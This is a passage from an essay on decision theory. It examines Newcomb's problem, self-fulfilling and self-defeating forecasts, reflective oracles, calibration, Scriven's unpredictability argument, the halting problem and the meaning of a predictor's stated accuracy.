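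Lu defends CDT's refusal with two versions of a penalty kick. A goalkeeper saves 99% of the penalties he faces, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker until the last moment, CDT recommends the gadget, because it stops the goalkeeper from reading the shot. If the goalkeeper instead picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget doesn't help the kicker and still leaves the scar. But if this goalkeeper remains 99% accurate about players who choose for themselves, those players score 1% of their penalties, while players who use the gadget score half of theirs.

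Lu grants that followers of CDT would do badly in a problem like Ahmed's, but blames the bad situation Death puts them in. This excuse is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, because the man in Damascus could have bought an even chance of living.

### Filling the box in proportion

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor needs a rule for agents that randomise. Nozick's rule leaves the large box empty for all of them. A predictor could instead forecast the more likely act, filling the box whenever r, the probability that the agent takes only the large box, is above one half. It could also fill the box with probability r, as the perfect predictor did in Aryal and colleagues' test. The table gives the agent's average payoff under each rule.

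| Chance of one-boxing (r) | Empty for anyone who randomises | Full if r is above ½ | Full with probability r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.6 | $400 | $1,000,400 | $600,400 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent can exploit a predictor that forecasts the likelier act by taking one box only slightly more than half the time, which earns nearly $1,000,500. Nozick's rule prevents this, but it is harsh on an agent with a tiny chance of slipping. If r is 0.999, that agent gets $1 on average. Filling the box in proportion avoids both problems. The average payoff is

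r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000 = $1,000 + $999,000r,

so each extra percentage point of one-boxing is worth $9,990, and the agent does best by always taking one box.

The proportional rule makes the contents match the act less often than is possible. The predictor draws the contents independently of the agent's coin, so they match the act (full for one-boxing, empty for two-boxing) with probability r² + (1 − r)². If the coin gives one-boxing a 60% chance, they match 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing.

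When the boxes are transparent, the rule has a solution even for the contrarian. Suppose the chance of a full box must equal the chance that she takes one box. The predictor can fill the box half the time. She takes both boxes when it is full and one when it is empty, so she also takes one box half the time, although the contents never match her act.

### Publishing the probability

The contrarian in that example sees only what is in the box. The predictor could also tell her the probability itself, which gives her something new to react to. Let p be the published chance that she will take one box, and let R(p) be her true chance of doing so after she hears it. The forecast is self-consistent if

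R(p) = p.

Economists discussed this problem decades before Newcomb devised his own. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions can make a public forecast false (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in an article on election polls the same year, replied that a correct public forecast can exist. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a correct forecast if the reaction is continuous and bounded (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly.

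A picture can prove the result for a single probability. The published chance p runs along the bottom of a square and the true chance R(p) runs up the side, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for R starts on the left edge, where it cannot be below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where it cannot be above it. If R is continuous, the curve has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

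Suppose, for example, that a chooser leans against whatever she hears, so that

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

Suppose the predictor tells her the probability that she will take one box. Her actual chance of doing so falls linearly from 0.9 if the forecast is 0 to 0.4 if the forecast is 1. A forecast p is correct if she takes one box with probability p after hearing it, so p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6.

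The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never discover the right number. Trial and error works in the example. A predictor that starts with 0.9 and then always publishes the last chance it observed will publish 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.6. With the reaction R(p) = 1 − p, the same method alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, even though 0.5 would be correct.

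Continuity is a more plausible assumption about crowds than about individuals. Palacio-Vera uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. Suppose that 1,000 people each take one box if and only if the published forecast of the share of one-boxers is below a personal limit, and that their limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the forecast rises, each person switches abruptly, but the share who take one box falls by only a thousandth at a time. A forecast of 0.5 is therefore correct to within about a thousandth.

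In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after errors. If enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how widely people will believe it. But results for one variable may not hold for a whole economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

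### An agent that reacts at one half

A single chooser can break the continuity assumption by taking one box exactly when the published chance is below one half:

- R(p) = 1 if p is below ½
- R(p) = 0 if p is ½ or more

No published chance is correct, because any number below ½ makes her certain to take one box and any other number makes her certain to take both. In the picture, the curve runs along the top of the square and drops to the bottom at ½, so it never meets the diagonal. There are no self-consistent predictions, as with a contrarian who hears only definite forecasts. The published chance always differs from the true one by at least ½.

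To behave like this, she has to distinguish 0.5 from every number just below it. Suppose she misreads the forecast by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. Her chance of taking one box then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. When the forecast is 0.5, her chance is exactly 0.5, so the forecast is correct.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a solution that keeps the threshold sharp. Their oracle, another imaginary device, answers questions about the behaviour of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The question O(M, p) asks whether program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle's answer is

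- 1 (yes) if the probability is greater than p
- 0 (no) if the probability is less than p
- either one, possibly at random, if the probability equals p.

Now let 1 stand for taking one box, and consider a program M that asks about itself and returns the opposite answer:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

If M took one box with a probability above ½, the oracle would answer yes and M would always take both. If the probability were below ½, the oracle would answer no and M would always take one. The probability must therefore be exactly ½, where the oracle may answer at random. If it answers yes half the time, M takes one box half the time and every answer satisfies the rules.

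A threshold of 0.3 works the same way. The oracle says yes with probability 0.7, and the program takes one box with probability 0.3. In the picture, the random answers add a vertical line that joins the two parts of the curve and crosses the diagonal. Fallenstein and colleagues use a more general fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for all such programs at once.

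The oracle solves the problem partly by limiting what the agent can learn. An agent told that its chance of one-boxing is exactly 0.5 can respond to that number every time, but an agent that receives a yes from the oracle can't tell whether the chance is above 0.5 or equal to it.

Fallenstein and colleagues use these oracles to build CDT agents that can reason about one another. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. If Death and the man in Damascus were such agents, with Death trying to match the man's city and travel costing nothing, the man would survive half the time. This is consistent, but Death is no longer the reliable predictor of the original story.

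Nobody could build the oracle described in *Reflective Oracles*. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can make guesses at their answers that eventually stop changing. It also describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. The choice of oracle can determine whether a program that returns the output of O(M, 0.5) always takes one box, always takes both, or does each half the time.

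### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster that can randomise can achieve a form of calibration even if people's reactions to its forecasts are discontinuous. The forecaster publishes predictions for n rounds, adjusting its method after each outcome. For each new forecast, it then uses the method from a randomly chosen round. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

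For the chooser with a threshold at one half, a forecaster could publish 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half. She takes one box after hearing 0.499 and both after hearing 0.5, so she takes one box 50% of the time, which is within 0.0005 of the average forecast of 0.4995. The forecasts would look accurate to someone who grouped all those between 0.49 and 0.51, but checking the two numbers separately would show that she always took one box after 0.499 and never after 0.5. Perdomo's guarantee for one standard algorithm covers only checks that vary continuously with the forecast, so it excludes a check for exactly 0.5.

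A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. If a chooser takes one box with whatever probability the forecaster publishes, so that R(p) = p, every forecast is correct. Always forecasting 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict any particular choice, while always forecasting 1 predicts every choice correctly. Perdomo shows more generally that a forecaster can pass all such checks and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

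Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy does not ensure a self-consistent forecast either. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster that cannot influence the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0. For the chooser with R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 0.575 raises her chance of one-boxing to 0.6125 and lowers the average penalty to 0.23875. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable as well as by being accurate.

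Even a self-consistent probability does not determine what the predictor should put in the box on a particular day. If a forecast of 0.6 is exactly right about the chance, the predictor can still name the act correctly at most 60% of the time. A calibrated probability is therefore not enough for a version of Newcomb's problem that requires the predictor to name the act correctly 99% of the time.

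### The Unexpected Clanging

In Leong's puzzle *The Unexpected Clanging*, no action or reward depends on the prediction. A toy monkey sits in one of two boxes and will clang its cymbal in an hour. Shortly before then, a person settles on a final estimate p of the probability that the monkey is in the first box. Omega has already simulated the person's whole deliberation and chosen the true probability q by this rule:

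- q = p/2 if p is above 0
- q = 1 if p is 0 or the person has no estimate.

No estimate is correct. If the estimate is positive, the actual chance is half of it, and an estimate of 0 puts the monkey in the first box for certain. Leong designed the puzzle to show that the difficulty in Death in Damascus can arise without a decision, because another process can depend on a person's expectations alone.

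One commenter asked why a slight error should matter. An estimate of 0.01 makes the true probability 0.005, and a smaller estimate is off by even less, so the puzzle is hard only if the estimate has to be exactly right. The case of the chooser with a threshold at one half is harder in this respect, because any published estimate is wrong by at least 0.5.

Another commenter noted that computable functions are continuous, which suggests that Omega could not carry out the rule, because a program that read the digits of p one at a time could never confirm that all of them were 0. But a person with an hour to think will probably settle on a number that can be written down in full, and Omega can check whether it is 0. A reflective oracle would remove the difficulty in a different way. If Omega could only ask the oracle whether the estimate was above 0, the oracle could answer yes when the estimate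 was exactly 0. Omega would then halve 0, and the estimate would be correct.

Several commenters suggested using quantum randomness, which Omega could not foresee if current physics is right. If the person only has to name a box, choosing by a random quantum event gives an even chance of being right. But it need not help the person get the probability right, since someone who randomly settles on either 0.2 or 0.8 is wrong either way if Omega has set q at 0.1.

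Another commenter pointed out that the person can still know how q depends on p. Someone who settles on 0.4 can work out that the true probability is 0.2, and can safely bet on that figure as long as Omega responds only to the official estimate.

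## The argument that no predictor can be accurate about everyone

Omega's rule for the toy monkey leaves a person with no correct estimate, and a contrarian leaves a predictor with no correct forecast to show her. Some people conclude that the predictor in Newcomb's problem could not exist. Their argument has four premises:

1. The predictor is right about every possible agent.
2. Some possible agent obtains the predictor's forecast before it acts.
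3. That agent can do the opposite, whichever forecast it obtains.
4. The forecast is a definite claim about what the agent will in fact do.

The conclusion is that there is no such predictor. To prove it, let 1 and 2 again stand for taking one box and taking two. By premises 2 and 3, some possible agent follows the policy π(1) = 2 and π(2) = 1. By premise 4, the forecast about this agent is either 1 or 2, and it is right only if π(p) = p. Neither forecast meets that condition, so the predictor is wrong about this agent, which contradicts premise 1. (The word "can" is enough in premise 3. Premise 1 covers every possible agent, including one that always does what this agent could do.)

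Lowering the predictor's accuracy to 65% does not help if that figure is supposed to hold for any agent it might meet. A contrarian who sees the forecasts makes every one of them wrong. An agent can also defeat the predictor without seeing them. Suppose that the predictor leaves its forecast partly to chance, and that the agent can work out s, the probability of a one-boxing forecast. The agent takes both boxes if s is at least ½ and one box otherwise. The forecast is then right with probability

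- 1 − s if s is at least ½
- s if s is below ½

and neither of these can exceed ½. If s is 0.65, for example, the agent takes both boxes and the predictor is right 35% of the time.

A comment on the forum post *Newcomb's Problem* describes a similar agent, but with a predictor that reports a probability. The agent runs the predictor's program on itself and does a given act if and only if the program gives that act a probability below 50%, so it never does what the predictor rates as more likely.

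### Accuracy about the people who play

Premise 1 is the easiest to give up, because a predictor can be right about 65% of a particular group while being wrong about every contrarian in it. The forum thread *Is Omega Impossible?* opened with the suggestion that assuming an infallible Omega might be like assuming that 2 + 2 = 5, from which one can prove anything. Several people replied that the problem doesn't need an infallible predictor, since one-boxing has the higher expected value at any accuracy above 50.05%. One of them claimed to have guessed people's choices in such problems correctly slightly more than half the time, which takes some knowledge of people but not a theory of every possible agent.

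How the predictor achieves its accuracy still matters. Another participant imagined an Omega that asks people what they will do and believes them. This Omega might do better than chance, since some people are honest, but the best response is to promise to take one box and then take both.

The thread also contains a defence of the perfect predictor as the limit of predictors whose accuracy approaches 100%. This is reasonable for the standard problem, where EDT recommends one-boxing at every accuracy above the threshold, but it fails for the transparent problem under the full-box rule, where EDT recommends two-boxing at every error rate above zero and has no recommendation at zero.

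In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, Schlesinger (1977) denies that the predictor has great powers of prediction and holds that no evidence could establish its skill. The four premises do not support such a strong claim. They show only that for each predictor there is a possible agent that would defeat it, and the predictor may never face that agent.

### Working out a secret forecast

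In the standard problem nobody tells the chooser the forecast, so premise 2 depends on whether she could work it out. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) thought that people sometimes can, and that this makes some of their choices unpredictable in principle. He begins with cases where a person learns of the prediction. An insurance agent who reads a driver's record and refuses to cover him has in effect told him to expect another accident, and the driver may then take more care and prove the agent wrong. Even someone who only suspects that a prediction exists can do this if he knows what the predictor knows about him, because he can draw the same conclusion and act against it.

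Scriven's proof concerns a predictor P who has information I about a chooser C. It assumes that

- C cares more about surprising P than about any difference between the alternatives
- C knows that P is relying on I
- C has time to work out everything that I implies about the choice.

If I implies that C will choose a certain alternative, C will know this and choose another. So I implies either a false prediction or none at all. This is worse for P than having to announce a prediction that then fails, because P could avoid that failure by keeping the prediction secret. Secrecy doesn't help here, because I implies no true prediction.

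Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that this proof has a hidden premise. P's failure makes C unpredictable in principle only if P could do enough calculation, since otherwise a better-equipped predictor might have succeeded. C must also be able to calculate enough to copy P's work before choosing. Scriven assumes that P and C can both meet these requirements when they face each other. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to believe it.

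Suppose, for example, that P predicts C by running through C's reasoning step by step, and C evades P by running through P's. To finish, each needs more steps than the other takes. If P can take 1,000 steps and C only 500, C has to choose before it has worked out P's prediction, and P predicts correctly. If C can take 2,000, it can follow all of P's reasoning, but P runs out of steps and has to guess. P could have enough steps for any given C, and C could have enough for any given P, but they can't both have enough at once.

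Many people suggest that P should make a prediction and then reverse it. Lewis and Richardson answer that C copies P's final prediction, however many times P reverses it. They also consider an avoider with no limit, who postpones the choice until the calculation is complete. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and the two would calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true. They do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

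Lewis and Richardson grant that for each predictor there is some possible avoider it cannot predict, but they deny that a single avoider could defeat every possible predictor. Their reply defends the idea that every person is predictable by somebody, which is compatible with no predictor being right about everybody. The argument against premise 1 requires only what they grant, because it concerns one predictor at a time. Once that predictor has a fixed limit, an agent with a higher limit can work out its forecasts.

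Scriven's comparison with Gödel's theorem also fits this weaker claim. The theorem shows that each formal system of a certain kind has some statement it cannot prove, though a stronger system may prove it. Similarly, a better predictor may foresee a choice that defeated a weaker predictor, but another agent will defeat the better one.

A predictor with no fixed limit on how long it can calculate is harder to refute this way. If every agent has a deadline and the predictor can always calculate for longer than the agent it is predicting, no agent has time to repeat the predictor's calculation. Premise 2 is then false as long as the boxes are closed and nobody leaks the prediction.

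### A device that is told the forecast

Unlimited time and computing power don't guarantee an accurate forecast if the predictor must reveal it before the predicted system responds. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Somebody feeds the box a prediction of which light it will flash, and the box then flashes the other one.

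Ismael asks how this can be true in a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence with complete information about such a universe could predict its whole future. If a computer inside the universe could do this, someone could connect it to the box with the lights. The computer's prediction should be correct because it has all the relevant information, but the box always flashes the light that the computer didn't predict.

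Determinism does not guarantee that such a computer is possible. The future follows from the total state of the universe, and a system inside the universe cannot verify that it has recorded all of that state. However many past events it has recorded, an unrecorded object somewhere could still change what happens next. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so what happens here tomorrow depends partly on influences that cannot have reached anyone here today.

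The forecast is also one of the causes of the flash, so to calculate which light will come on, the predictor needs to know what it will predict. Once it has worked that out, it has a reason to change its prediction. An observer outside the universe would not have this problem if its forecasts never entered the universe.

For Newcomb's problem, the effect of the forecast matters more than the predictor's missing information. The predictor only has to be good at foreseeing one kind of choice, which does not require knowing the state of the whole universe. Even complete information would not help it if it had to show its forecast to a contrarian. Ismael's point about the total state explains why determinism does not produce a contradiction, but the wiring of the box is enough to make every displayed forecast false.

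### Freedom and computing power

One could keep premise 1 by denying that the agent can do the opposite of what is predicted. A box with two lights would then have to malfunction every time it meets the predictor. Ismael compares this to stories in which a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather and fails because his gun jams or he slips on a banana peel. Such stories are consistent, but every attempt needs its own accident, whose causes must have been in place since the beginning of time. Physicists expect restrictions of this kind where causes run in loops, but it would be surprising if wiring up two lights were enough to produce them.

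For a person, Scriven proposes an experiment in which a predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven then turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted, so after ten rounds the chance that none of them matched is less than one in 1,000. The calculation is odd, because an all-knowing psychologist who heard the announcement "left" would predict "right". But premise 3 doesn't depend on it. If Scriven turns right on hearing "left" and left on hearing "right", he has shown that he can do the opposite of either forecast.

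An agent can easily act against a forecast she knows, but working out a secret one may take more computing power than she has. She is still free to choose even if she cannot carry out the strategy "work out the forecast and do the opposite", though people sometimes argue that the predictor has then taken away her freedom. In front of closed boxes, she can take one box or both, just as a chess player who cannot foresee her opponent's reply can make any legal move. She lacks the information that would let her make her choice depend on the forecast.

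That defence does not apply when the boxes are transparent and the forecast is unconditional, because the chooser then has the information. To be right about everyone, the predictor would have to interfere with some people's choices. Scriven similarly concludes that God could know what we will do only by keeping some of that knowledge from us or by taking away our ability to act against it.

### Forecasts of something other than the act

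Premise 4 fails if the predictor makes a conditional forecast, as it does under the full-box rule. Such a forecast can be true of anyone, including a contrarian.

Scriven considers a related objection, that the chooser C is perfectly predictable because he will do the opposite of whatever the predictor P predicts. He replies that this does not identify the act, since an onlooker who knows that P has predicted one of ten alternatives knows only that C will choose one of the other nine. This reply is weak when there are two alternatives, because C then has only one way to contradict P. C might also want to prove the onlooker wrong, but someone with n alternatives can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once. With two alternatives, C therefore cannot defy both P and an onlooker who disagrees with P.

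A predictor could also forecast how often the chooser will do something. Scriven thinks the chooser can defy this too, by doing the act (100 − r)% of the time if the predictor forecasts r%. That works for every forecast except 50%, which comes true. To make every forecast false, the chooser's frequency has to change abruptly at some forecast. Scriven raises the possibility of such a jump against Simon's theorem about election forecasts. If enough of a candidate's supporters desert him as soon as a forecast puts him ahead, their reaction jumps at 50% and the theorem does not apply.

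### The halting problem and the empty box

In one online discussion, two participants argued about a chooser whose strategy is to work out what Omega has done and do the opposite. One maintained that either the chooser cannot carry out some strategies or Omega cannot predict everyone, and added that if Omega could predict everyone, it could solve the halting problem.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it will stop or run forever. No program can do this. Suppose a program H could. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then stops if H predicts that D runs forever and runs forever if H predicts that D stops. H is therefore wrong about D. In this proof, D is a contrarian and H is its predictor, with stopping and running forever in place of taking one box and taking two.

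The defender proposed that Omega should leave the box empty for anyone who tries to outwit it. Omega would then have a definite action in every case, and the story would be consistent. The objector replied that this changed the hypothetical, which was supposed to allow any strategy. Another participant thought the objector was the one changing it, because the problem describes a chooser whom Omega can predict. The objector also doubted that Omega could recognise every strategy that amounts to outwitting it, since this seemed to require solving the halting problem again.

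The defender answered by supposing that the chooser can complete only X steps of reasoning before the sun explodes, while Omega can complete many times more. Omega simulates the chooser for X steps, and if she has not chosen by then, it leaves both boxes empty. The objector complained that this limit prevented the chooser from carrying out some strategies. The defender replied that this was normal, and gave the example of being unable to predict the objector's next post and answer it in advance.

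The time limit deals with the halting problem, because Omega can always find out whether a program stops within X steps by running it for X steps. The theorem is about programs that may run forever, and a chooser who never finishes deciding never takes a box. The theorem also allows Omega to be right about any number of particular programs, since people can often prove that a particular program stops. The objector's chooser can still defeat Omega if she has more computing power, but in the usual story Omega has far more than she does.

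If Omega predicts that the contrarian will take both boxes and so leaves one empty, she gets nothing by taking only the empty box, but the prediction is still false. Omega avoids this mistake only if an empty box can also mean that it made no prediction, and then premise 4 no longer holds. A participant noticed the same problem with people who decide by tossing a coin. If Omega leaves the box empty for all of them, some will still take only that box, so Omega will be less accurate about one-boxers than it is usually said to be.

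The objector also raised transparent boxes, because a chooser can look in the large box and learn the forecast without calculating anything. The defender replied that Omega could then make conditional forecasts. Both sides had therefore changed the hypothetical. The objector was right if Omega must make true unconditional forecasts about choosers who learn them. But the defender was right if Omega needs only an instruction for every strategy, which is enough to calculate what each strategy earns.

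The objector also said that a problem ruling out predictions of Omega is a poor model of real games, in which each player tries to work out the other's strategy. This is a reasonable complaint about how widely the problem applies, but it does not show that the problem is inconsistent. The defender thought that players in real games mostly make conditional predictions, such as how an opponent would answer a certain move.

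### Problems that some agents make inconsistent

A decision theory determines the policy of any agent that follows it, so a problem's description may be consistent for followers of one theory and contradictory for followers of another. This was at issue in an exchange MIRI published between Nate Soares and an anonymous critic. The critic suspected that many problems with perfect predictors cannot arise, and noted that game theorists normally assume that players have correct expectations, including about themselves. Some of these problems seem to rule out such expectations.

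Soares agreed that agents can make such descriptions contradictory, but he considered this useful. CDT and FDT agents do so in the Cosmic Ray Problem by taking the $100. Soares thought the reason to run a decision theory on a machine is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely.

His other example is XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and can foresee how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

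- there are no termites and she will pay
- there are termites and she will not pay.

| Her policy on receiving the letter | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | no letter; loses $1,000,000 | letter; loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | letter; loses $1,000,000 | no letter; loses nothing |

The critic argued that refusing is the best plan beforehand, but paying is best once the letter has come. If the recipient pays, her house must have no termites, because otherwise the letter would be false. According to MIRI, EDT agents pay, while CDT and FDT agents refuse. Soares replied that paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, only when the letter arrives. If the chance of termites is 1%, a policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $10,990.

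Soares then explained how a refusal can matter in a situation that never occurs. Before sending anything, the predictor considers what would happen if the letter reached a house without termites. The homeowner would refuse, which would make the letter false, so the honest predictor does not send it. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". He thought a homeowner holding the letter should reason as if she might be in a contradictory situation that the predictor is only imagining.

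Soares also argued that such contradictions arise in problems without predictors. A deterministic agent does only one of the acts it considers, so a complete description of the agent contradicts its doing any of the others. An agent that works out the consequences of each act and then does the best one makes it contradictory for itself to do anything worse. He expected the same reasoning to apply to his example even if the predictor were right only 99% of the time.

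The critic replied that FDT may be the best policy to adopt beforehand, but that someone who cares only about her own life from now on should follow CDT once she has heard the news. The homeowner would also refuse under CDT, so switching to it would not change her choice. It would change the choice of someone who sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box, and in that case the critic's position is close to Schwarz's.

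Soares's answer to the charge of inconsistency works for XOR blackmail because the predictor can be accurate whatever the homeowner's policy is. A homeowner who would refuse to pay cannot receive the letter if her house has no termites, but she can receive it if the house has them, and the letter is then true. But a man who reads Death's appointment book and always goes to the other city makes both possible entries false. His policy would save him if Death had to write a true entry, but Death cannot write a true entry for someone who follows that policy.

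## What a stated accuracy of 99% commits a problem to

If only one traveller in 100 always went to the city Death didn't write down, Death could still write a true entry for each of the other 99. Many versions of Newcomb's problem also have a predictor that is right only 90% or 99% of the time. The number of contrarians that is compatible with such a figure, and what a player should conclude from it, depend on which forecasts the percentage covers.

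### Three ways to count

A predictor could be "99% accurate" in at least three senses:

- 99% of all its forecasts are right.
- It is right about 99% of the players who take one box and 99% of those who take both.
- 99% of its one-boxing forecasts come true, and so do 99% of its two-boxing forecasts.

These are statements about P(C), P(C | A) and P(C | Y), where C means that the forecast is right, A is the player's act and Y is the forecast. Suppose 10,000 people play and only 100 take one box. The table compares two predictors that are each right 99% of the time overall.

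| Share of forecasts that are right | Always forecasts two-boxing | Equally good with both kinds of player |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 99% | 99% |
| Players who take one box | 0% | 99% |
| Players who take both boxes | 100% | 99% |
| Forecasts of one-boxing | none made | 50% |
| Forecasts of two-boxing | 99% | 99.99% |

The predictor in the first column has no skill. Neal (2026) recounts in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker at first thought the predictor in Newcomb's problem worked this way. Stalnaker assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing for everybody and be right about 90% of the time. He later admitted he had been wrong about what people choose.

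The predictor in the second column is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, but half of its one-boxing forecasts are wrong. It fills the box for 99 of the 100 one-boxers and, by mistake, for 99 of the 9,900 two-boxers.

A predictor can also be 99% accurate in the third sense and still be wrong about almost half of the one-boxers. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 players take one box, and that 99% of each kind of forecast comes true. The predictor then forecasts one-boxing for only about 102 players, of whom 101 take one box. It forecasts two-boxing for the other 99 one-boxers, who therefore find nothing in the box. The record in Arbital's story, where everyone who saw a full box took only that box, measures accuracy in this third sense.

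EDT uses the second sense, because it asks how likely the million is given each act. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) also writes the predictor's accuracy this way, using Jeffrey's method of setting a table of probabilities beside the table of payoffs. Let r₁ be the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and r₂ its accuracy about two-boxers. One-boxing has the higher value for EDT when

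r₁ × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − r₂) × 1,000,000,

or r₁ + r₂ > 1.001. Sjölander states the same condition as a difference: a two-boxing forecast must be more likely for two-boxers than for one-boxers by more than 0.001. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, the threshold is the familiar 0.5005.

The predictor that always forecasts two-boxing has r₁ + r₂ exactly equal to 1, so an EDT agent takes both boxes even though 99% of the forecasts are right. But if a predictor is right about 99% of two-boxers, it needs to be right about very few one-boxers for an EDT agent to take one box. If it is right about only 2% of them, one-boxing has an expected value of $20,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

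### Levi's complaint

The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in 1975 in *Newcomb's many problems* (reprinted as Levi 1978). According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that P(C) is close to 1. That does not determine the probability of each forecast given each act, which EDT needs, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for players who take one box and players who take both. Accuracy within each group measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people take one box. If both groups have the same accuracy, the overall accuracy is also the same, whereas a high overall accuracy implies little about the smaller group. Neal's requirement repairs the problem, but Levi was right that "almost always correct" is too vague. A track record resolves this vagueness only if it includes enough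 players of each kind.

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave their subjects the necessary figures in a 1992 experiment that Neal describes. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. Of those who had taken only the closed box, 92% had supposedly found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. This gives r₁ = 0.92 and r₂ = 0.83. The other box held 20 points, so the sum had to exceed only 1 + 20/250 = 1.08 for EDT to recommend one box, and 65% of the subjects took one. (The program did not exist.)

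### How many contrarians the figure allows

Suppose that the boxes are transparent, the predictor makes unconditional forecasts, and a share c of the players are contrarian. Every forecast about a contrarian is false, so even if the predictor is right about everybody else, its overall accuracy is at most

1 − c.

A stated accuracy of 99% implies that no more than one player in 100 is contrarian. If some of the others decide by coin tosses that the predictor can't foresee, the limit is lower.

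The limit also applies to a predictor that is equally accurate about both kinds of player, since its accuracy about each kind then equals its overall accuracy. If its accuracy can differ between the two kinds, the predictor can choose where to make its errors. Suppose that 10,000 players include 100 contrarians, 100 people who always take one box and 9,800 who always take both.

| What the predictor does for contrarians | Right about those who take one box | Right about those who take both | Right overall |
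|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty, so they take one | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| Fills the box, so they take both | 100% | 98.99% | 99% |

With the usual payoffs, CDT and EDT agents take both transparent boxes whatever they see, so a predictor facing only these agents could have any accuracy up to 100%. If a sceptic offers each agent $1,500 for making the predictor wrong, they will all contradict the prediction, and the predictor's accuracy must be zero. Adding the bonus to the problem therefore requires changing either the stated accuracy or the agents.

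Neal calls transparent versions not entirely coherent, because contrarian and conforming players cause trouble. That verdict is too strong for a predictor that is right 99% of the time about a population with few contrarians. But a contrarian who knows her own policy can't apply the 99% to herself, because she knows that the forecast about her is wrong.

### Whether the two arguments assume different probabilities

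When the large box is closed, contrarians can't see the prediction, so this limit does not apply. Some writers nevertheless think the standard problem is defective. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that the arguments for taking one box and for taking two belong to different games. Newcomb, with whom Benford had worked, did not insist on a perfect predictor.

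Their argument starts from two ways of writing the joint probability of the act and the forecast:

P(A, Y) = P(Y | A) × P(A) = P(A | Y) × P(Y).

A one-boxer, called Fearful, uses the first. The predictor fixes P(Y | A), its accuracy for each act, and the player chooses P(A). A two-boxer, called Realist, uses the second. The predictor fixes P(Y), and the player chooses P(A | Y). She doesn't know the forecast, so the probability she gives each act can't depend on it.

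Each game has a clear best choice, but nobody can play both at once. Suppose that the predictor correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and that a player takes one box with probability ½. She then takes one box with probability 0.9 if the forecast was one-boxing and 0.1 if it was two-boxing. Realist requires these two probabilities to be equal. They can be equal only if the player is certain to take one box or certain to take both, given a predictor that is equally accurate about both acts and better than chance.

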